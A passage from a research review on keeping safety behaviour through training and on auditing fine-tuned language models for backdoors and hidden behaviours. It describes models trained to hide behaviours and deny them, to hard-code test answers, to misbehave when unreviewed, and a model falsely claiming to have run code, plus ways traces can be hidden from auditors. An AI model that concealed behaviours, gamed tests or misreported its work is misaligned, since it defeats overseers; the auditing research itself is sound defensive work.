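However, the safety copy refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 percentage points lower on general capability tests. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were, so the safety copy kept more of its tendency to refuse but was not clearly safer. The benefit almost disappeared, falling to about 0.5 points, when the team added the same amount of safety text to a model already trained on four trillion tokens. A developer of a large modern model would probably need far more safety text.

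*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models first trained on safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining, rather than at the beginning or end, kept the most safety through later fine-tuning on mathematics. This may be because a model benefits from learning how ordinary text works before it learns how to respond to harmful text.

For values, the studies disagree about how much timing matters. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the misalignment rate after post-training was 13.2% when examples of good behaviour appeared throughout pretraining, and 15.2% when they were added only in the last 1% of base-model training. The late version used less than a tenth as much synthetic text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reflections added late hardly improved values. The examples in *Alignment Pretraining* showed AI systems facing choices much like those in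 the test. Such examples may be easier to learn late than general principles attached to unrelated web pages.

Adding such examples lowered the models' average score on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. The reflections mostly preserved capabilities, apart from a small drop in the larger models that received them during midtraining. A developer also has to generate tens of millions of reflections and, to include them from the start, pretrain the model again.

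### Replay, restraint and repair

Replay requires much less extra training. In the chemistry experiment it added only 3,000 examples to 60,000, and it worked whether or not a model had learned the character early. Its main drawback is that the replayed safety data came from the models' own earlier SFT, and a company that downloads an open model often doesn't have the original data. The company could try safety examples from elsewhere, but the experiment doesn't show whether those would work as well. A full assessment of replay's drawbacks would also compare how much chemistry the models learned with and without it.

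Limiting how much a model can change works less well. Thede and colleagues tried LoRA with low ranks and averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. Both reduced forgetting, but the models learned less law. Harmon and colleagues found that averaging weights did not reliably prevent forgetting. Replacing half of the legal training data with general data didn't consistently help either, and it made the models even less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

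Safety behaviour can also be repaired after fine-tuning. Latif and colleagues tried this on VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, using only 30 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Their method tests many slightly altered copies of the model and moves the weights towards the copies that behave best, while pulling the weights back towards their starting values to protect other abilities. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while accuracy on 200 mathematics problems went from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without the pull towards the starting values, unsafe responses fell only to 13.8%.

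The method used only thirty prompts, but it generated 90,000 answers to them and needed a strong commercial model to grade those answers. The same model also graded the final test, so the improvement may partly reflect how that model grades. The team tested the repair on only one model, in one training run, and didn't measure whether the repair made the model refuse more harmless requests.

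## What the location of a change means for audits

A company that downloads a fine-tuned model, or buys one from a contractor, usually can't see the training data. Its auditor wants to know what the fine-tuning taught the model, whether that includes anything nobody asked for, when the new behaviour appears, and whether the model still refuses the requests it refused before. Questioning the model gives part of the answer, but a behaviour may appear only with a topic, type of user or secret phrase that the auditor never thinks to try.

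An auditor can also look for traces of the change in the model's internal states, its output probabilities, its weights, or its response to a little further training. A change can be obvious in one of these and nearly invisible in another.

### A constant shift in the internal states

Narrow fine-tuning can alter a model's internal states even on text that has nothing to do with the training. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this to work out what a model learned. Their method has five steps:

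1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 web texts, and record their internal states at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the original model's state from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all the texts.
3. Turn each average into words by inserting it into a short prompt and checking which tokens the model then predicts.
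4. Add a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's states while it answers 20 ordinary requests.
5. Give the words and answers to another language model, which can also question both models, and ask it what the fine-tuning was for.

The averaging removes differences that depend on the particular text. If the difference were (2, 1, −1) on one text and (2, −1, 1) on another, the average would be (2, 0, 0), the part that is the same for every text.

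For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the team added the average difference and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks.

The team tested 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning had taught 20 of them false facts, made six misaligned by training them on bad advice, taught six a word-guessing game and given one a love of cats. With the results of steps 3 and 4 and five questions to the models, GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. Without those results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. This standard was lenient, since naming the subject of the bad advice, such as medicine, was enough. Under a stricter standard that required important details, GPT-5 succeeded in 30% of cases with the results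 and 1% without them.

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking text more likely whatever the input. When Minder and colleagues restored the original model's value along this one direction, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary web text.

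If that is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. The team mixed web texts into 40,000 documents of false facts. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade never rose above the minimum for naming the topic. The mixing also made one of the three models learn the false facts noticeably less well, but it affected the other two much less. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

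Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to interpret and may be poor substitutes for models with broader training. A clear trace gives an auditor good evidence of narrow training, but the absence of one is only weak evidence against it, because someone could hide a behaviour from this method by adding ordinary data to the training set.

### Tokens that become slightly more likely

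*Diff Mining* looks for the same kind of trace in the output probabilities, including those of tokens the model would almost never choose. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on ordinary text and compute, for every token v in the vocabulary after each context x,

Δᵥ(x) = fine-tuned model's logit for v − original model's logit for v.

They list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then count how often each token appears across all the lists. Their suggested settings of 1,000 texts and 30 positions per text produce 30,000 lists. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" from one in a million to one in 50,000, the model will still hardly ever write "cake" in an article about football, but the logit will have risen by about 3, which may put the word on most of the lists.

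This method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture of fine-tuning data and web text, and an agent given those tokens made better guesses about the training. The team also tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which grade answers during training, and then to hide those beliefs. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate", matching a belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, and "Kotlin", matching one about that programming language. The tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

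An auditor would learn less from those tokens than this suggests. "Population" is easy to connect with a belief about quoting a country's population if the auditor already has the list of beliefs, but hard to interpret otherwise. The tokens also depend on the choice of text. Spanish and multilingual texts brought out words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

The tokens can reflect the format of the training data as well as its content. Kocher and colleagues studied a model trained on false facts about baking and about comments in Python code, and grouped the raised tokens that tended to rise together. One group concerned baking and another coding, but a third consisted almost entirely of capitalised fragments from the headings of the training documents. An auditor without a harmless model trained on similar documents to compare against might mistake such a group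 for a sign of hidden behaviour.

### The same behaviour taught in two ways

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, to test auditing tools on a wider range of models. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, show in many conversations, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain situations.

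They taught each behaviour in two ways. One set of models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which an AI system showed the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, meaning not to describe the behaviour when asked, using either SFT or KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which learns from separate good and bad examples. According to Anthropic, KTO reduced confessions to under 2%.

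The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had another language model write many opening passages for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. On models trained with documents, the success rate reached 86.6% after SFT against confessing and 82.6% after KTO, but the tool helped much less with models trained on conversations.

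Tools that read or changed the internal states did less well. For models trained through SFT not to confess, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the models were document-trained, but made little difference if they were conversation-trained. They made results slightly worse for models trained with KTO. Part of the problem was that the agent didn't always use what it found. When it examined a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers, a sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

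None of these tools compared the model with its starting point. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* makes that comparison by applying the singular value decomposition to each matrix's weight difference and keeping only the strongest direction. Adding just this part to the starting model's weights gives a new model, which then receives 15 prompts asking about unusual habits. The hope is that the strongest direction holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training not to confess, so that a model without the weaker ones will admit to the behaviour.

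On AuditBench, this method found the behaviour in 85–98% of attempts for models trained on documents, but in only 18–38% for models trained on conversations, about the same as ordinary questioning. The investigator was GPT-5, which is probably stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with those from the original tools, but the gap between the two kinds of training is too large for that to matter much.

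One likely reason for the gap is that documents teach a model to describe the behaviour, while conversations only teach it to behave that way. Before they were trained not to confess, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation-trained models 10.5%. Removing the concealment can't make a model describe a behaviour it never learned to describe. The weight differences of document-trained models were also more concentrated in their strongest direction, so keeping only that direction lost less of the change.

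How AuditBench was built may have helped too. Sheshadri and colleagues froze the first low-rank addition to the weights, trained a second one to stop the model from confessing, and added the two together. This may keep behaviour and concealment more separate than training the same weights twice would. With the same batch size and a single pass through the data, 40,000 documents also give 5,000 training steps, compared with 750 for 6,000 conversations. If the extra steps made the behaviour's part of the weight difference larger, that part would be more likely to produce the strongest direction. Nobody has tested this, but the amount of training could explain some of the difference between documents and conversations.

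Keeping only one direction also assumes there is one main behaviour to find. On a model with 52 beliefs about reward models, the first direction revealed none. Keeping two or three directions revealed three beliefs, and with three directions the investigator also began to suspect that reward models were involved.

Depending on how developers train a model to favour Russia's interests, the model may be able to describe that preference or may only show it in certain conversations. An auditor who doesn't know how the model was trained can't tell which to expect, and shouldn't assume the preference is absent because the model doesn't report it.

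It may be possible to teach a fine-tuned model to describe how it was changed when it cannot already do so. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 models to keep returning to one topic each, but only when the prompt contained a secret code. They trained a single adapter on 4,660 of these models to make a fine-tuned model name its topic, and tested it on the other 100. The descriptions scored 4.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on the answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter also worked with types of trigger that were absent from its training data. However, all the models had the same kind of hidden behaviour, and the results were weaker for one of the two models tested with all their weights trained. An auditor would need much more varied training examples to cover unknown behaviours.

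### Harmful training in the weights

If an auditor knows what kind of training to worry about, it's possible to compare a model's weights with known examples of that training. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, made three sets of reference models from the same starting point. One learned to comply with harmful requests, one to refuse them, and one to do harmless tasks. They call the average weight difference of the first set μ_C, and the average of the two harmless sets, each counted equally, μ_N. They then fit an unknown model's weight difference as

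ΔW ≈ a μ_C + b μ_N,

with a and b at least zero, and use a/(a + b) as the score for harmful training. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.9, the score is 0.25.

The team tested this on 760 models whose training data ranged from 0% to 100% harmful examples. Within each of four model families, the rank correlation between that percentage and the score was at least 0.986. In the most convincing control, both models in each pair trained on the same prompts in the same order, but one learned to comply with the harmful requests and the other to refuse them. A randomly chosen compliant model scored higher than a randomly chosen refusing one 98.8% of the time. The score therefore reflects the answers the model learned to give, not just the presence of dangerous subjects in its data.

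This is compatible with the earlier finding that mathematics, safety and harmful training change many of the same directions, because the score depends on which way an update pushes along those directions and the overlap measure does not.

The method works only for the kinds of training that its reference models represent. Some models had a backdoor that made them give toxic answers only when the prompt contained a secret word. The method had a 23.2% chance of ranking one of these models above a clean one, much worse than guessing. Adding backdoored reference models raised this to 72.1%. The score could also miss a model that lost its refusals through training on harmless data, since its weight difference might well resemble that of the harmless references.

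### False alarms and a backdoor in generated code

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) gives the clearest figures on false alarms. The test used Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, fine-tuned to write code for web requests. Some versions had a backdoor that was triggered by a secret phrase in the prompt and made the code contact an address ending in ".invalid" instead of the task's address, which ended in ".test".

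A script turned each weight difference into a one-page summary without running any text through the model. Part of the summary showed what the last layer's MLP did given the vector for a single token. In one backdoored version, the input "test" raised "invalid", which happened in none of 22 clean reference models. GPT-6 Astra then read the summary along with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change.

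It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false alarm rate of 2.2%. When the description allowed the change of address, it flagged only one of the 47, so whether a model was flagged depended on both what had changed and whether the change was wanted.

Even a 2.2% false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one in 100 models has a backdoor and an auditor checks 10,000. The auditor would flag about 85 of the 100 backdoored models but also about 217 of the 9,900 clean ones, so fewer than three in ten flagged models would have a backdoor.

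Bulut also compared the weights with output probabilities. A second summary listed the tokens that were more likely in the fine-tuned model than in the original on six example tasks with correct answers and no secret phrase. With this summary, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models. Evidently the backdoor slightly raised the probability of "invalid" even without the secret phrase.

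The gap was much larger for models trained with LoRA. The reviewer found none of the 48 backdoors from the weights, but found 41 from the output probabilities. LoRA had changed only the attention weights in these models, so the part of the summary about the last layer's MLP was empty. The backdoor still affected the output because changes in attention pass through all the later layers.

Both summaries rely on the example tasks containing the words that the backdoor affects. The weight summary also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address. Bulut didn't test an attacker who knew about the method, and such an attacker could presumably choose changes that leave less obvious words.

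### Comparing what the models write

An auditor who can only send prompts can use another language model to compare the two models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected answers to 1,000 real user prompts from each model in a pair. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, and the team grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group as a claim, such as "this model gives more harmful advice". They then checked the claims on 500 new prompts. The claims were about as accurate as those from a method based on a sparse autoencoder, and usually easier to interpret.

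For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the claim about harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but it identified the right model every time it applied. The comparison also showed that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68, which a fixed safety test would probably have missed.

Both methods failed on a model trained to assume the user is a woman. Few of the prompts were likely to bring out this assumption, and the model rarely showed it even on those. The methods instead reported shorter answers and occasional broken text.

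Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* let an agent write its own prompts, and the agent missed the same assumption. It reported that the fine-tuned model used less formatting and no longer mentioned being an AI when it gave safety advice. Spot checks suggested that these differences were real, and the agent rarely invented differences when it compared two identical models. Its reports on the fine-tuned model would still mislead an auditor who assumed that the most visible change was the one the developers had intended.

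Comparing two models worked better than questioning one when the behaviour was subtle. In one test, a model changed the usual indentation of its Python code whenever a prompt mentioned an animal. The agent that saw both models noticed the indentation but not the connection with animals. The agent that saw only the altered model instead reported that the model's stories kept using the same few names.

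### Training the model a little more

A suspected behaviour can also show in how quickly a model learns it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune a model on obvious examples of the behaviour while training only a random fraction p of the available weights. They then compare the result with training all of them:

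R = (behaviour score with fraction p) / (behaviour score with all available weights).

If training 5% of the weights gives a score of 40 and training all of them gives 80, R is 0.5. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should reach a high R with few weights, because it only has to learn to show it in more situations. The test works best mostly at 3–25% of the weights, because training too few teaches nothing and training too many lets every model learn the behaviour.

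The team first tested five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers, and five matched models that had learned to behave well under the same instructions. Ten attempts to draw out the misbehaviour with prompts did not distinguish the two groups, but training 5% of the weights distinguished them in all five cases.

It also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. These models had been trained on conversations and then with KTO, the combination that AuditBench's agent found hardest. But the agent had to discover an unknown behaviour, while Kane and colleagues supplied examples related to each behaviour. They also chose models that showed their behaviour clearly. The comparison model hadn't been through any similar fine-tuning, so some of the faster learning could be a general effect of the earlier fine-tuning.

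The test can also work without a second model, by comparing several behaviours in the same one. Another group had found that Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code it hasn't run. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two behaviours the group's search hadn't found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. But some behaviours may be easier than others for any model to learn, so this comparison is weaker than one with a matched model. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour.

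### When an auditor needs the starting model

Most of these methods need the starting model, but they need different kinds of access to it.

| Method | What it needs besides the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Activation differences | The starting model's internal states |
| *Diff Mining* | The starting model's logits, and the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) |
| Keeping the strongest weight direction | The starting model's weights |
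| Score for harmful training | The starting model's weights, and reference models trained from it |
| One-page weight summary | The starting model's weights, and clean reference models trained from it |
| Comparing written answers | Permission to send prompts to the starting model |
| Limited further training | Permission to train, examples of the behaviour, and a control model or control behaviours |
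| Questioning with generated prompts | Nothing, though some versions need control over the prompt format |

An approximate starting point is sometimes enough for an audit. Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat models with the base models from before any chat training, and their agent identified the false facts about as well as it had with the exact starting models. This probably works only when the latest training was narrow enough to stand out from the earlier training.

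Methods that subtract weights can give seriously misleading results when the starting model is wrong, as the likely mix-up between two releases of Qwen3-14B showed. An auditor should confirm the starting checkpoint before drawing conclusions from a weight difference.

If the starting model isn't available, the fine-tuned model with different instructions may serve as a substitute. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that amplifies the difference between the fine-tuned model's logits and a reference model's during generation. On AuditBench, this method matched the results of keeping the strongest weight direction. It could also use a reference prompted to behave safely in place of the starting model.

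### What an audit should include

An audit should use more than one method, because each has missed changes that another could detect. Output comparison is a sensible first step because it needs little access and found the LoRA backdoors that the weight summary missed. An auditor with the weights can then add methods that don't depend on the behaviour appearing in the model's output.

Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If four independent checks each flag 2.2% of clean models, about 8.5% of clean models will fail at least one (1 − 0.978⁴). A flag is best treated as a lead to investigate. If the token list points to chocolate, the auditor can ask the model for recipes and check whether it adds chocolate where it doesn't belong.

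Measurements should also fit the behaviour being tested. Tests of refusal should measure the model's states just before it answers, because a probe at the end of the request can give normal readings in a model that has stopped refusing. Tests of character need whole answers and several turns of conversation.

A matched benign fine-tune is the most useful control. It should start from the same checkpoint and use the same training method, amount of data and subject, but without the suspected behaviour. It will share many of the side effects of fine-tuning, such as shorter answers or a preference for capital letters, so the auditor can concentrate on the remaining differences. A company without the supplier's data can train such models on its own examples, as Bulut assumes, though that study didn't test reference models made with a different training recipe. Because training runs vary, several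 controls are better than one. Bao and colleagues needed four to eight reference models of each kind to get nearly the same results as with 16.

The auditor should also train a copy of the model further and repeat the tests on it, because models that refuse equally well now may differ after more training. This training should include the kind of data that users are likely to add, and some general instruction data, which often weakened refusals in the earlier experiments. If the auditor suspects a particular hidden behaviour, a short training run on examples of it can show whether the model learns it unusually fast. The benign control should go through the same training so that the auditor can tell whether a lost refusal or a quickly learned habit is unusual for that kind of model.
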